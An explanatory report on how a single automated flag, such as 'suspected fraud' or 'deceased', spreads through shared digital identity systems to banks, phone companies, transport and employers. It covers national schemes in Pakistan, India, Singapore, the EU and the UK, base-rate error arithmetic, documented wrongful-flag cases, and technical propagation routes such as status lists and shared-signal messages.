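# How One Automated Flag Spreads Through Shared Digital Identity Systems, and What Limits It

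## One credential, many services: the background

A digital identity system is the set of records, documents and software people use to prove who they are to a bank, an employer or a government office. In many countries people still use a different document for each purpose, but some governments have moved towards a single number, card or app that many unrelated services accept. This saves a good deal of trouble, but it also means that one adverse mark can shut a person out of many services at once.

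In a hypothetical case, software at a national registry wrongly marks a woman's record "suspected fraud" on Monday because her fingerprints resemble somebody else's. Four organisations then turn her away because of that one record. On Tuesday her bank refuses a withdrawal. On Wednesday her phone company, which is re-verifying its customers, cuts off her line, and on Thursday the railway refuses to sell her a ticket. She was due to start a job the following week, but the employer cannot confirm that she is allowed to work and hires someone else.

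Most of these steps have real counterparts. *Pakistan*, a country profile by the advocacy group Nationality for All, last updated in August 2025, describes a national identity card that is not legally compulsory but that people need for bank transactions, SIM cards, passports, driving licences and train tickets. Pakistan's government has blocked cards over doubts about the holder's citizenship. The job step in the example resembles a British government plan, announced in September 2025 and since dropped, that would have required workers to show a state-issued digital ID before an employer could hire them.

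The woman's flag was a mistake. Other flags are lawful penalties or protective measures, and some governments have deliberately used identity systems against a group. All three can spread through the same connections, but they need different remedies.

### The basic terms

An *identifier* is a number or other string that picks out one person's record, such as a social security number. A *credential* is the ID number, card, app or login that a person presents to prove their identity. In *Human-Centric Digital Identity*, a guide for government officials, Garber and Haine (2023) use the OECD's definition of a credential as a set of electronically recorded and "trusted" assertions about a user. They add a caution about the word "trusted", because any organisation can issue a credential and people can even issue their own.

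Someone who loses a card usually gets a new one with the same identifier. Any mark against that identifier therefore carries over to the new card, unlike a mark against only the old card, which does no further harm.

A *flag* is an adverse mark on a person's record, such as "suspected fraud", "deceased" or "not eligible". A *false positive* is a flag on someone to whom it does not apply. A *relying service* is any bank, employer, carrier, phone company or agency that accepts the credential and acts on its status. A *consolidated identity* is an arrangement in which many unrelated relying services depend on the same credential or the same underlying record.

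*Suspension* makes a credential invalid temporarily, and *revocation* makes it invalid permanently. The Star's *Singapore's GovTech steps up Singpass policing, with anti-fraud team on 24/7 e-patrol* (2025) reports that police in Singapore may direct GovTech, the government's technology agency, to suspend compromised accounts on Singpass, the national login. Suspension suits a stolen login because the rightful holder will want it back. If a suspension has no end date, the holder will find it harder to tell from revocation. Nationality for All notes that re-verifying a blocked card in Pakistan has sometimes taken as long as five years.

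### Two terms from engineering

"Blast radius" originally meant the distance over which an explosion does damage. Software engineers, especially those who run large cloud services, borrowed the term for the share of a system or its customers that a single fault harms. They try to keep that share small by dividing the system, much as shipbuilders install internal walls, called bulkheads, to confine water to one compartment of a damaged ship. A cloud provider may run many independent copies of a service and assign each customer to one, so that a bad update to one copy affects only that copy's customers.

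A circuit breaker is a switch that opens automatically when too much current flows through a wire. A house normally has several, so a faulty kettle can cut power to the kitchen without affecting the bedrooms. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised a version for programs in his 2007 book *Release It!*. One program counts its failed calls to another. When the count passes a set number, the breaker "opens" and stops the calls, so that the first program does not stall waiting for answers. After a pause, the breaker lets a trial call through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

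In identity systems, the *blast radius* of a flag is the set of services a person loses because of it, weighted by how important each service is and how long its loss lasts. A *circuit breaker* is a rule or technical device that stops a flag from spreading or taking effect until some condition is met, such as a human reviewer confirming the flag.

The analogy needs care because the part that fails is now a person's access to services. An engineer can disconnect a faulty server to protect everything else, but disconnecting the suspect part of an identity system cuts off a person, and if the flag is false, the disconnection itself is the harm. The breaker therefore has to stop the flag from spreading while leaving the person connected. A data centre can also switch to a second server, whereas a well-run identity system exists partly to make sure that nobody has a second identity. Monitoring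 works less well too, because a fault that completely locks out one customer in a million barely shows in a provider's figures.

A flag sometimes needs to spread quickly, although engineers also want every fault to stay where it started. If a thief is using a stolen login to open bank accounts, the victim is better off when every bank learns of it within minutes, and a rule that slows all flags equally will delay that warning too.

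### Three degrees of consolidation

How far a flag can reach depends first on what the services share.

At the lowest degree, people hold separate credentials with separate records behind them, as is largely the case in the United Kingdom. The country has neither a national ID card nor a single citizen identifier, according to UK Parliament's committee inquiry page *Digital ID*. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) describes how people prove who they are with passports and driving licences, often backed by bank statements and utility bills. A problem with someone's driving licence does not invalidate their passport, and a person refused by one service can often satisfy another with different papers.

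At the middle degree, people still hold separate credentials, but these depend on one shared record. For example, the issuers of a person's driving licence, bank card and SIM registration may all check the same population registry, so a flag there can undermine all three. This degree is easy to overlook because counting someone's credentials doesn't reveal the record they share.

At the highest degree there is one credential for everything, and losing it closes every service that asks for it.

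Real systems do not sort quite so neatly, partly because services check credentials at different times. Some check only when a customer signs up, so a later flag blocks new accounts but leaves old ones running. Others check at every use or re-verify existing customers from time to time, so a new flag can cut off someone who has been a customer for years. A shared login also does not by itself link the data held in different systems. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the UK, points out that after someone logs in, government must still match that person to the right record in each system, and that poor-quality data makes this difficult. This fragmentation probably slows the spread of flags, but bad matching could also attach a flag to the wrong person.

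### Where five national schemes stand

The table places five schemes on this scale as of early December 2026. The last three columns show whether people need the credential, or can use it, in each sector.

| Scheme | Degree of consolidation | Status | Payments | Transport | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singpass (Singapore) | Middle: one login that opens the way to separate bank and phone accounts | In use | Opening bank accounts | Unclear | Unclear |
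| CNIC (Pakistan) | Closest to the highest | In use; phone version since March 2025 | Needed for bank transactions | Needed for train tickets and driving licences | No general hiring rule confirmed |
| Aadhaar (India) | Middle: one identifier shared by many services | In use | Voluntary for bank accounts | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Lowest to middle: separate documents in one app | Late; most countries will miss the deadline of 24 December 2026 | Some banks must accept it as proof of identity from the end of 2027; not a means of payment | Some operators must accept it from the end of 2027 | No requirement announced |
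| UK digital ID plan | Would have added one state credential | Cancelled in July 2026 | No requirement announced | No requirement announced | At first compulsory for proving the right to work, then optional |

No scheme in the table uses one credential for payments, transport and employment, and no country is known to do so in full. Pakistan comes closest. Its Computerized National Identity Card (CNIC) covers banking and much of travel, and it affects work at least indirectly. Nationality for All reports that in Machar Colony, a settlement in Karachi, most women and children without access to citizenship have ended up peeling shrimp for more than ten hours a day.

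Singpass matters most when people sign up for services. The Star reports that thieves had used stolen Singpass accounts both to open bank accounts and to register mobile lines. Singapore also restricts banking and phone services for people who lend their accounts to scammers, a lawful penalty that does not depend on Singpass alone.

In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar, the country's twelve-digit identity number, for state benefits but struck down the rules that made it compulsory for bank accounts and mobile phone numbers. The following year, Parliament allowed voluntary use for both.

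Each EU member state must offer its residents a digital wallet, a phone app that holds versions of documents such as an identity card and a driving licence, but accounts of their progress conflict. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had delivered one. A wallet company's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, still listed three in production in late October and gave 2 January 2027 as the German launch date. But on 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, who said that practically no country would be on time. The accounts may differ because they count different things as a wallet. The tracker lists Denmark's app as "Live / Pending" while noting that it lacks the full set of functions, and according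 to Ozols, the European Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

The wallet limits the reach of a flag in one respect, because its use is voluntary. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's Information System Authority, explains that people can keep using other electronic identification, such as an ID card. Public bodies must accept the wallet from the end of 2026, and a year later the duty may extend to certain firms in banking, telecommunications, transport, healthcare, energy and education. Use may not stay voluntary, however. Roberts (2026), who has studied such systems in ten African countries, argues in *The problem with digital-IDs* that governments promise an optional ID to win approval and that banking, travel and healthcare later come to depend on it. The EU rules keep the alternatives open for now,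 but his argument is a reason to watch whether services keep accepting them.

The British government made its planned digital ID optional in January 2026, and in July a spokesperson for the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would shelve it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) put the estimated cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Employers must still check every recruit's right to work and may do so digitally, through private firms. GOV.UK Wallet, the government's own app for storing official documents, is a separate project. Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* cites the lawyer Richard Oliphant, who has seen no suggestion that ministers will scrap the app. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, also presume it will go ahead. Britain therefore stays near the bottom of the scale, though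 with more digital checking than before.

### The case for consolidation

Governments want fewer and stronger credentials partly to reduce fraud. A forged utility bill can fool a clerk, but a machine can check who issued a well-designed digital credential and confirm that nobody has altered it. A shared credential also gives investigators one place from which to act. Singapore stations more than ten specialists at the police's anti-scam command to look for misuse of Singpass, and a member of that team told The Star that thousands of fraudulently opened financial accounts and SIM cards had been shut in 2024. However, criminals open some such accounts using stolen Singpass accounts, so the shared login helps them too.

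Enrolment is faster too. Officials deciding whether someone qualifies for a service now typically ask that person for information and cross-check it with other departments, often under complicated data-sharing agreements. The National Audit Office expects that a digital credential could supply the proof at once, provided that the infrastructure for checking it exists. A digital credential can also reveal less than paper does, because a customer can prove that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth.

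The strongest argument for digital identity systems concerns people who have no identity papers. Garber and Haine cite a World Bank estimate that at least 800 million to one billion people lack legal identification, and the United Nations has set a target of legal identity for everyone by 2030. A first official credential may let these people open a bank account, enrol in school and vote, and the risk that a flag might later block this access can seem remote. Pakistan's registry sends vans to enrol people in rural districts, and says about 96 per cent of adults now have a card. But it requires a link to a father or husband, which excludes some women and children, and stateless people cannot enrol. As more services require the card, it becomes more useful to holders, while life gets harder for people who cannot get one.

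Critics add that concentration makes every failure larger. Roberts calls central registries a single point of failure, mainly because hackers or insiders could leak everything at once. Diehm and Royer (2026), in *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, a fiercely polemical study, cite a flaw introduced in Estonia's ID cards in 2014 that went unnoticed for three years and weakened more than 750,000 of them. Leaks and faulty cards are different from a flag against one person, but all of them do more harm when everything depends on one credential. Diehm and Royer want identity split into compartments so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

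The National Audit Office notes that some countries use sector-specific identifiers, so that the tax office and the health service identify the same person by different numbers. A resident can still prove her identity once and use it in many places, but a flag under one number does not automatically match her record under another.

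## How automated systems raise flags, and how often they are wrong

An automated system raises a flag by applying a rule to data about a person. The rule can be as simple as checking whether two names are the same, or as complex as a statistical model built from millions of past frauds. Most flags come from one of four methods, and each tends to fail in a different way.

| Method | Input | Rule or model | Output | Typical error |
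|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record matching | Names, birth dates, travel records | Treats similar records as one person, or a missing record as evidence | "Potential match", "may have left the country" | A namesake, or a gap in the data |
| Anomaly scoring | Payments, devices, phone numbers | Compares activity with a customer's habits or with known fraud | A risk score or band | Honest but unusual behaviour |
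| Biometric comparison | Face photos, fingerprints | Measures similarity and applies a threshold | "Same person" or "no match" | A lookalike, or an old photo |
| Inferred eligibility | Tax, payroll, vehicle and electricity records | Links records to a family and tests them against limits | "Not eligible", "deceased" | Somebody else's car, or a wrong estimate of income |

A flag does no harm until an organisation acts on it, for example by stopping a payment or cutting off a phone line, and a person may review the case before that happens. The wrong flags described below were mistakes rather than deliberate attacks on a group, and most arose in lawful programmes against fraud or overspending.

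### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose that a country has 50 million bank accounts and that criminals run 0.1 per cent of them, or 50,000. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. It then produces:

- 45,000 true flags (90 per cent of 50,000)
- 249,750 false flags (0.5 per cent of 49,950,000)

Only about 15 per cent of the flags are correct, even though the detector classifies 99.5 per cent of all accounts correctly and its seller could truthfully advertise that figure. Honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, so the detector's small error rate on honest accounts produces more false flags than there are fraudulent accounts in the country.

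Statisticians call the share of fraudulent accounts the *base rate*. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching every fraud, instead of 90 per cent, would raise the share of correct flags only from 15 to 17 per cent. To make half the flags correct, the designers would have to cut the false-positive rate, *f*, from 0.5 to about 0.09 per cent. They could also use the detector where fraud is more common. If 1 per cent of accounts were fraudulent, about 65 per cent of its flags would be correct. Confirming each flag independently also helps.

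In the example, the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest customers, but 85 per cent of the customers it flags are honest. People easily confuse these two error rates. An agency can make a system sound almost harmless by quoting the first, but the second matters more to anyone deciding what to do about a flag.

### Matching records

The crudest matching uses names alone. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a US government sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* explains that the software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion put a "potential match" alert on the customer's credit report. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list.

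In 2011, a California car dealership refused credit to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, because of the alert. He led a lawsuit on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021), a jury's $60 million verdict shrank to $40 million on appeal before the Supreme Court overturned the award. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had suffered a concrete harm, and that the other 6,332 could not sue. These figures do not give an error rate, because they leave out any alerts that were correct.

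Gaps in travel records caused a different problem in Britain. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the data covered only flights and included people who had cancelled their trips, because airlines submit passenger details before departure. A person who flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned, as could someone in Northern Ireland who flew out from there but came back through Ireland and across the land border. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*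 describes how Eve Craven lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son.

HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed claimants who appeared to be still working in the UK before contacting anyone. In 54 per cent of the matches HMRC investigated, the claimant was ineligible. Those staff were not available for the main rollout, which began in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

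By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told MPs that by late July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people it investigated were eligible, so nine in ten flags were wrong.

The overall figures could be too high or too low. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled to the money. It also began allowing claimants to confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, which probably let some ineligible people through.

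Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the exercise would wrongly affect less than 1 per cent of recipients. The estimate was correct, as HMRC stopped payments to 14,400 eligible people, about 0.2 per cent of the families receiving the benefit. But they made up about six in ten of all the people whose payments it stopped.

A match can also be correct while the record behind it is wrong, and better matching does not prevent that kind of error. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that inaccurate information in a new watch-list system had led to people being wrongly held for extra border checks (*Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026).

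### Scoring transactions

Banks cannot investigate every payment, so they use software to score each one for risk. A model may compare a payment's size, time and recipient with the customer's habits, or look for features common to past frauds. The bank decides which scores lead to a warning, a delay or a refusal. But honest customers also do unusual things, and one who uses a new phone to buy a car while travelling may resemble a thief with a stolen password.

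In May 2025, India introduced a related score for phone numbers, the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which rates suspicious numbers as medium, high or very high risk. Banks and payment companies can use the rating to warn a customer or to delay or decline a transaction. The Ministry of Communications' *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures* (2026) credits the indicator with preventing potential frauds worth more than 14 billion rupees. The total is based on financial institutions' reports of declined transactions and alerts. The ministry does not say how many of these involved legitimate payments, which is needed to calculate what share of the flags was right. If some institutions counted every declined payment as a prevented fraud, false flags would have increased the total.

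### Comparing faces

Face-matching software turns each photo into a set of numbers and measures how similar two sets are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the photos as showing the same person. It makes a *false match* when it treats photos of two people as showing one, and a *false non-match* when it fails to match two photos of the same person. For any given software, a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

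The purpose of a check determines which kind of error does the harm. India limits each person to nine mobile lines, or six in some regions, and scammers have used forged documents to get more. A government tool called ASTR therefore searches subscribers' photos for the same face under different names. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition helps Indian authorities identify SIM fraudsters*, ASTR groups similar faces and then compares the names and other details, allowing for small differences in spelling. In this check, a false match can cause an honest subscriber to lose a phone line.

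According to Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections*, the government told Parliament in 2024 that it had identified about 8.1 million suspect lines and that phone companies had disconnected about 7.3 million of them after they failed re-verification. By February 2026 the ministry put the number of disconnections at more than 8.8 million. The published totals count fraudsters together with any owners who missed the message or could not produce papers in time, so the 2024 disconnection rate of about nine in ten does not show how many flags were right.

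The more photos a system searches, the more likely it is to return a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If a phone company compares a new customer with 100,000 stored photos, the chance of at least one false match is nearly 10 per cent. Close relatives among the stored photos would probably raise that chance further.

This has mattered more since August 2026, when the Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026) required phone companies to download, every day, a photo of each subscriber who has reached the limit on lines. They must compare new customers with these photos and refuse a line to anyone who already has the maximum. At first they could run this check a day after activation, suspending any line over the limit until they had resolved the matter. They had until 30 November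 to build the check into enrolment. The instructions set no maximum error rate and leave disputes to the department's regional offices.

When people must pass a face scan to receive a benefit, a false non-match can deny it to them. Since July 2025, pregnant women and nursing mothers in India have had to pass one to receive food from a national nutrition programme. The software compares their faces with their Aadhaar photos, which may be years old, and faces change with pregnancy, age and illness. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (2026) presents an investigation by the news outlet Decode, which found that nearly half of those eligible had been unable to get their rations. Other obstacles may have contributed, so this figure is not the software's error rate. The government has since extended the system to children aged three to six.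 For a child without an Aadhaar number, the software usually checks the mother's face, and Decode's follow-up for the Pulitzer Center found that a failed match removes the child from the programme.

### Inferring eligibility from linked databases

Governments also link databases to work out whether a family is poor enough to qualify for help. The system must match each record to the right person and then draw the right conclusion from it. Examples from two Indian states show how each step can fail.

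Telangana introduced a system called Samagra Vedika for its subsidised food scheme in 2016. It searches up to 30 government databases and links records that seem close enough, because the same person's name and address may appear in different forms. Families who own a car do not qualify for the food. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow. The software had wrongly linked her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

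State officials have said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official, also defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, saying it was up to 95 per cent efficient at filtering out spurious applications. That figure appears to be the share of bad applications caught (*c* in the formula above), so it doesn't show how many good ones the system rejected.

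In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck about 1.9 million cancelled food cards in the field. By July the state had processed 205,734 applications for a recheck and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. This figure covers only families who applied and whose cases officials had finished, so it is not an error rate for the whole system. It may also be too low, because the government that had cancelled the cards also decided the rechecks. For example, officials conceded to Bee that the car was not her husband's, but then refused her on the grounds that her family earned too much, which the reporters found to be untrue.

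In Haryana, the weak point was often the conclusion drawn from the records. The state gives each family an eight-digit number, the Parivar Pehchan Patra or family ID, and uses the linked records to decide who qualifies for welfare. The chief minister's written reply in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023) lists the evidence the state uses to check income. It ranges from direct evidence, such as tax returns and government payrolls, to much looser evidence, such as an estimate based on the family's electricity use. The five members of a local committee, including a volunteer and a student, also each assess the family's income before "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure.

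Daya Kor, a widow, lost her pension because the database listed her income as 600,000 rupees a year, about $7,200. It listed the same income for her nine-year-old granddaughter. The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) describes her case. It also reports that the chief minister admitted that, of 63,353 people whose old-age pensions the state had stopped on the basis of the database, 44,050 (70 per cent) were eligible.

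An earlier reply, also in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), covered pensions of every kind. By February 2023, the state had stopped 104,655 pensions and restored 67,614 of them. About half of the restored pensions were in one district, Yamunanagar, nearly all from a single year in which officials stopped 35,535 pensions and restored 32,741. A faulty batch of data could explain this spike, though the government gave no cause. In the rest of the state, officials restored about half of the pensions they had stopped. The chief minister said the cancellations were based on information pensioners had supplied themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the child's income.

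The database also listed living people as dead, an error that happens in the United States too. Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows because its records showed that they had died. The reporters say several thousand of them were alive, though most may well have died. Dhuli Chand, aged 102, got his pension back only after he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession with a placard stating that he was alive. His family had already visited government offices at least ten times.

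### What newer models have changed

In these schemes, machine learning has mostly changed where flags arise and how quickly they take effect. India's face matching began as a search for fraud among existing phone customers, but people must now pass it to get a phone line. Mothers must also pass a separate face check to receive their food. The official descriptions of the phone checks and the fraud indicator give no measured false-flag rates, so it is impossible to tell whether accuracy has improved along with speed.

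Language models could add evidence that older software handled badly, such as a claimant's letter explaining a long absence. The official accounts of these British and Indian systems do not mention language models, so their results provide no error rate for one. The same base-rate arithmetic would apply to a language model as to any other detector, and a model with access only to flight data could not detect that someone had come home by train.

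In the British case, HMRC brought back a simplified check against a second source of data, payroll records, in October 2025. The check removed 22 per cent of the matches in the rollout, and HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

### When a person stands between the flag and the consequence

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff decided on each suspension. But those decisions were a weak safeguard, because HMRC's standard procedure was to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and ask for evidence afterwards. With the payroll check gone, the temporary staff also had little besides the travel data to help them spot a mistake.

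In Telangana, officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but not to accept its answer. An official with a long queue of applicants has an incentive to agree, and the reporters found that officials often sided with the algorithm even when families brought proof.

The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that an HMRC spokesman has since promised families a month to show that they still live in the country before any suspension. The new process began in March 2026 and again starts with the payroll check. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and just under half of the closed cases were ineligible. These early results may not be typical, but they suggest that about half the flags are still wrong. Eligible parents who answer in time still have to deal with a letter and some forms, but their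 payments now continue.

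## The routes by which a flag reaches other services

In the opening example, a national registry flagged one woman and four organisations turned her away. Her bank may have checked her digital ID and found it suspended, while the railway may have searched a list it had copied from the registry weeks earlier. A service can also lock her out without learning of the flag, if it sends login codes to her phone and the phone company has cut her off.

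The table lists five routes. Each can carry a flag that reflects a mistake, a lawful penalty or a deliberate exclusion, and the receiving software often cannot distinguish between them.

| Route | Who sends | Who receives | Speed | Who decides the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential status | The issuer, or a body it authorises | Every service that checks the credential | Minutes to a day or so | Each service |
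| Copied list | The list's owner | Organisations that load the list into their own databases | Whenever they next update | Each recipient |
| Live query | The central registry, when asked | The service that asked | Seconds | The service that asked |
| Event message | A login provider or other subscription source | Subscribers | Seconds, or at the next collection | Each subscriber, unless a contract binds it |
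| Dependency | Nobody | Any service that relies on the lost phone line, email or login | At the next login | Nobody considers the flag; the service's ordinary login rules apply |

The speeds follow from how each route works, and one slow organisation can lengthen any of them.

### Changing the status of the credential

A digital ID on a phone is a file that the issuer has signed electronically. The signature stays valid even if the issuer later withdraws the ID, so services need another way to learn of the withdrawal. One way is a *status list*, a file on the web that records the current status of many IDs.

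The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted one version in May 2025. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, describe a list that normally holds a single bit, a 0 or a 1, for each credential. Suppose that the registry gives the woman's ID position 94,567 in its list. The ID contains that number and the list's web address. When she shows the ID at her bank, the bank's software takes four steps:

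1. It checks the signature and expiry date on the ID.
2. It downloads the list, or opens a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature on that too.
3. It decompresses the list and reads the bit at position 94,567.
4. If the bit is 0, the ID is still good. If it is 1, the registry has revoked or suspended the ID, depending on the stated purpose of the list.

The registry flags her by changing the bit to 1 and publishing the list again. It does not have to contact the bank or the railway, or know that they exist.

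The list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has withdrawn only a handful of IDs. Its length protects privacy because the issuer learns only that someone downloaded a file covering many people. If services had to ask about one driving licence at a time, the issuer could learn each time the holder showed it at a bar.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has approved a similar design and was preparing it for publication in November 2026. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) allows up to eight bits per credential. Two bits are enough for the three standard values, "valid", "invalid" and "suspended". The W3C version can use separate lists for revocation and suspension, so one ID may have a position in each. The W3C rules do not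 let an issuer undo a revocation, so if the registry wrongly revokes a person's ID, that person needs a new one.

The two standards number the bits within each byte from opposite ends. Software that uses the wrong order will usually read somebody else's status, and may reject a person who has no flag.

### What one bit leaves out

A single bit cannot show whether an ID was flagged because of a stolen phone, suspected fraud, a court order or a clerical error. Because different services read the same bit, the registry also cannot use it to mark an ID as unsuitable for opening a loan but still good for buying a train ticket.

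The bit also doesn't show whether the facts on the credential are true. Longley and colleagues give the example of a university degree. If someone compromises the system that signed the digital certificate, the certificate may have to be revoked, but the graduate still has her degree. An employer who sees only the 1 might wrongly conclude that she never earned it.

The W3C standard allows longer entries that carry a message, such as "pending review" or "rejected", but anyone who can download the list may be able to read them. Longley and colleagues warn that an issuer could add a message such as "canceled due to illegal activity" after giving out the credential, without the holder noticing. Fraudsters could use detailed statuses to choose whom to contact and what to say. The messages are meant for software developers, and the standard advises against showing them to end users, so the flagged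 person may not see the explanation.

Looker and colleagues caution that even a "suspended" status reveals private information, and suggest that issuers consider revoking a credential and issuing a new one rather than suspending it. That may suit a holder whose phone replaces the ID automatically, but it is worse for someone who has to visit an office and prove her identity again because of a mistake.

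Under both standards, the service that reads the bit decides what to do about it. The service also has some control over how soon it sees a change. In one of the IETF examples, the list has a "time to live" of 12 hours (43,200 seconds), after which services should download a fresh copy. A bank that downloads the list at 8 a.m. could miss a flag raised at 9 a.m. until 8 p.m., and it could miss a correction for just as long. If the bank cannot obtain or verify a list, the IETF draft recommends that it reject the credential. A long server failure could therefore shut out everyone on the list once the saved copies expire.

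A flag can also reach a service that the person last visited years ago. A bank, for example, can save a customer's position number and keep checking the bit after her visit. This is useful to banks that must re-verify their customers, but it also lets other organisations monitor people without their knowledge. Longley and colleagues suggest that an issuer could replace each credential every three months and give it a new position, so that the old number could no longer be used to track the person.

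The body that publishes the statuses can be different from the one that issued the credentials. Whoever controls the status list can withdraw one stolen ID, or set thousands of bits in a single update and disable the IDs of an entire group.

### Copying a list into other databases

A flag can also spread through a copied list. The list's owner sends out a file or lets other organisations download it. Each recipient loads the file into its own database, searches it for its own customers and often marks their accounts. This creates a *downstream copy*, a flag stored by another organisation that stays there until someone removes it.

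India now requires phone companies to download photos daily, so a new entry can reach every company within about a day. British banks also share fraud markers through a common database.

Copies can pass through several organizations. In the TransUnion case, the false alert about Sergio Ramirez arose at an intermediate step, when TransUnion matched his name to the government's sanctions list. The list contained no error about him, so no correction to it could have cleared him.

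When the original list is wrong, a correction has to follow the same path as the flag. If three organisations pass a list along and each updates once a day, the correction could take up to three days to reach the last one. This assumes each update also deletes old entries. An organisation that only adds new names will keep the flag indefinitely, and the list's owner may not know who has received it second-hand. Rahinah Ibrahim faced this kind of spread after an FBI agent put her on a US watchlist by mistake in 2004.

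### Asking the central record

With a live query, the service sends an identifier to the registry whenever it needs an answer, rather than keeping a list. The registry replies from its current record. Web browsers have used a similar system, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, to check whether a website's security certificate is still valid.

The registry usually answers within seconds, and the answer is as up to date as its records. The service still decides how to respond, but the registry controls how much detail it receives. A bank told only "not valid" has little information to weigh. With the reply "address unconfirmed", it could postpone a new loan and leave the customer's current account open.

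Privacy is the main drawback. Looker and colleagues point out that a browser making such a query discloses to a third party which website its user is visiting. A national registry that answered every query itself could build a record of where each person banks, travels and applies for work. Live queries also stop working when the registry fails, and the bank must then either serve people without checking them or turn everyone away.

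### Sending a message to subscribers

Event messages exist because a check at login soon goes out of date. Someone who signs in to a shop with an account from another company may stay signed in for weeks. If a thief takes over that account on the second day, the shop needs to know before the next login.

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, announced the final versions of three specifications for such warnings. The Shared Signals Framework defines how services exchange the messages. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) defines messages about account security, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes that occur while someone is logged in. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, the aim is to stop thieves from using one stolen account to break into others and to help people recover their accounts.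 These flags are protective, but a provider can send one about the wrong person.

The framework calls the sender a *transmitter* and the subscriber a *receiver*. As Darimont explains in *Introduction to the Shared Signals Framework*, the transmitter can push each message to the receiver in real time or leave it for the receiver to collect. An "account disabled" message, which Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues (2025) define in *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0*, would travel like this:

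1. A login provider disables an account because it suspects a thief has taken it over.
2. It writes a short signed message that names the sender, the recipient, the account and the event, "account disabled". It may add a reason.
3. It sends the message to the subscribers whose subscriptions cover that account.
4. Each subscriber checks the signature and finds the matching customer. It may then end her session, block her login, ask for more proof or do nothing.
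5. If the provider later restores the account, it can send an "account enabled" message.

The reason field is optional, and the specification lists only two values for it, "hijacking" and "bulk-account". The second presumably refers to accounts created in large numbers for abuse. Neither value fits a court order or a suspected payment fraud, so a provider acting for one of those reasons may leave the field blank.

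The message has no standard expiry date either. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) prohibits the usual expiry field so that software does not confuse these messages with login tokens. A provider may add its own fields, such as the date a block ends, but receivers must ignore any they do not understand. The provider therefore cannot count on every receiver to recognise that date.

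"Account enabled" has no fields of its own, so subscribers get the same message whether the provider has recovered the account from a thief or found that there never was one. A shop that has marked the customer as suspicious in its own records gets no indication that it should remove the mark.

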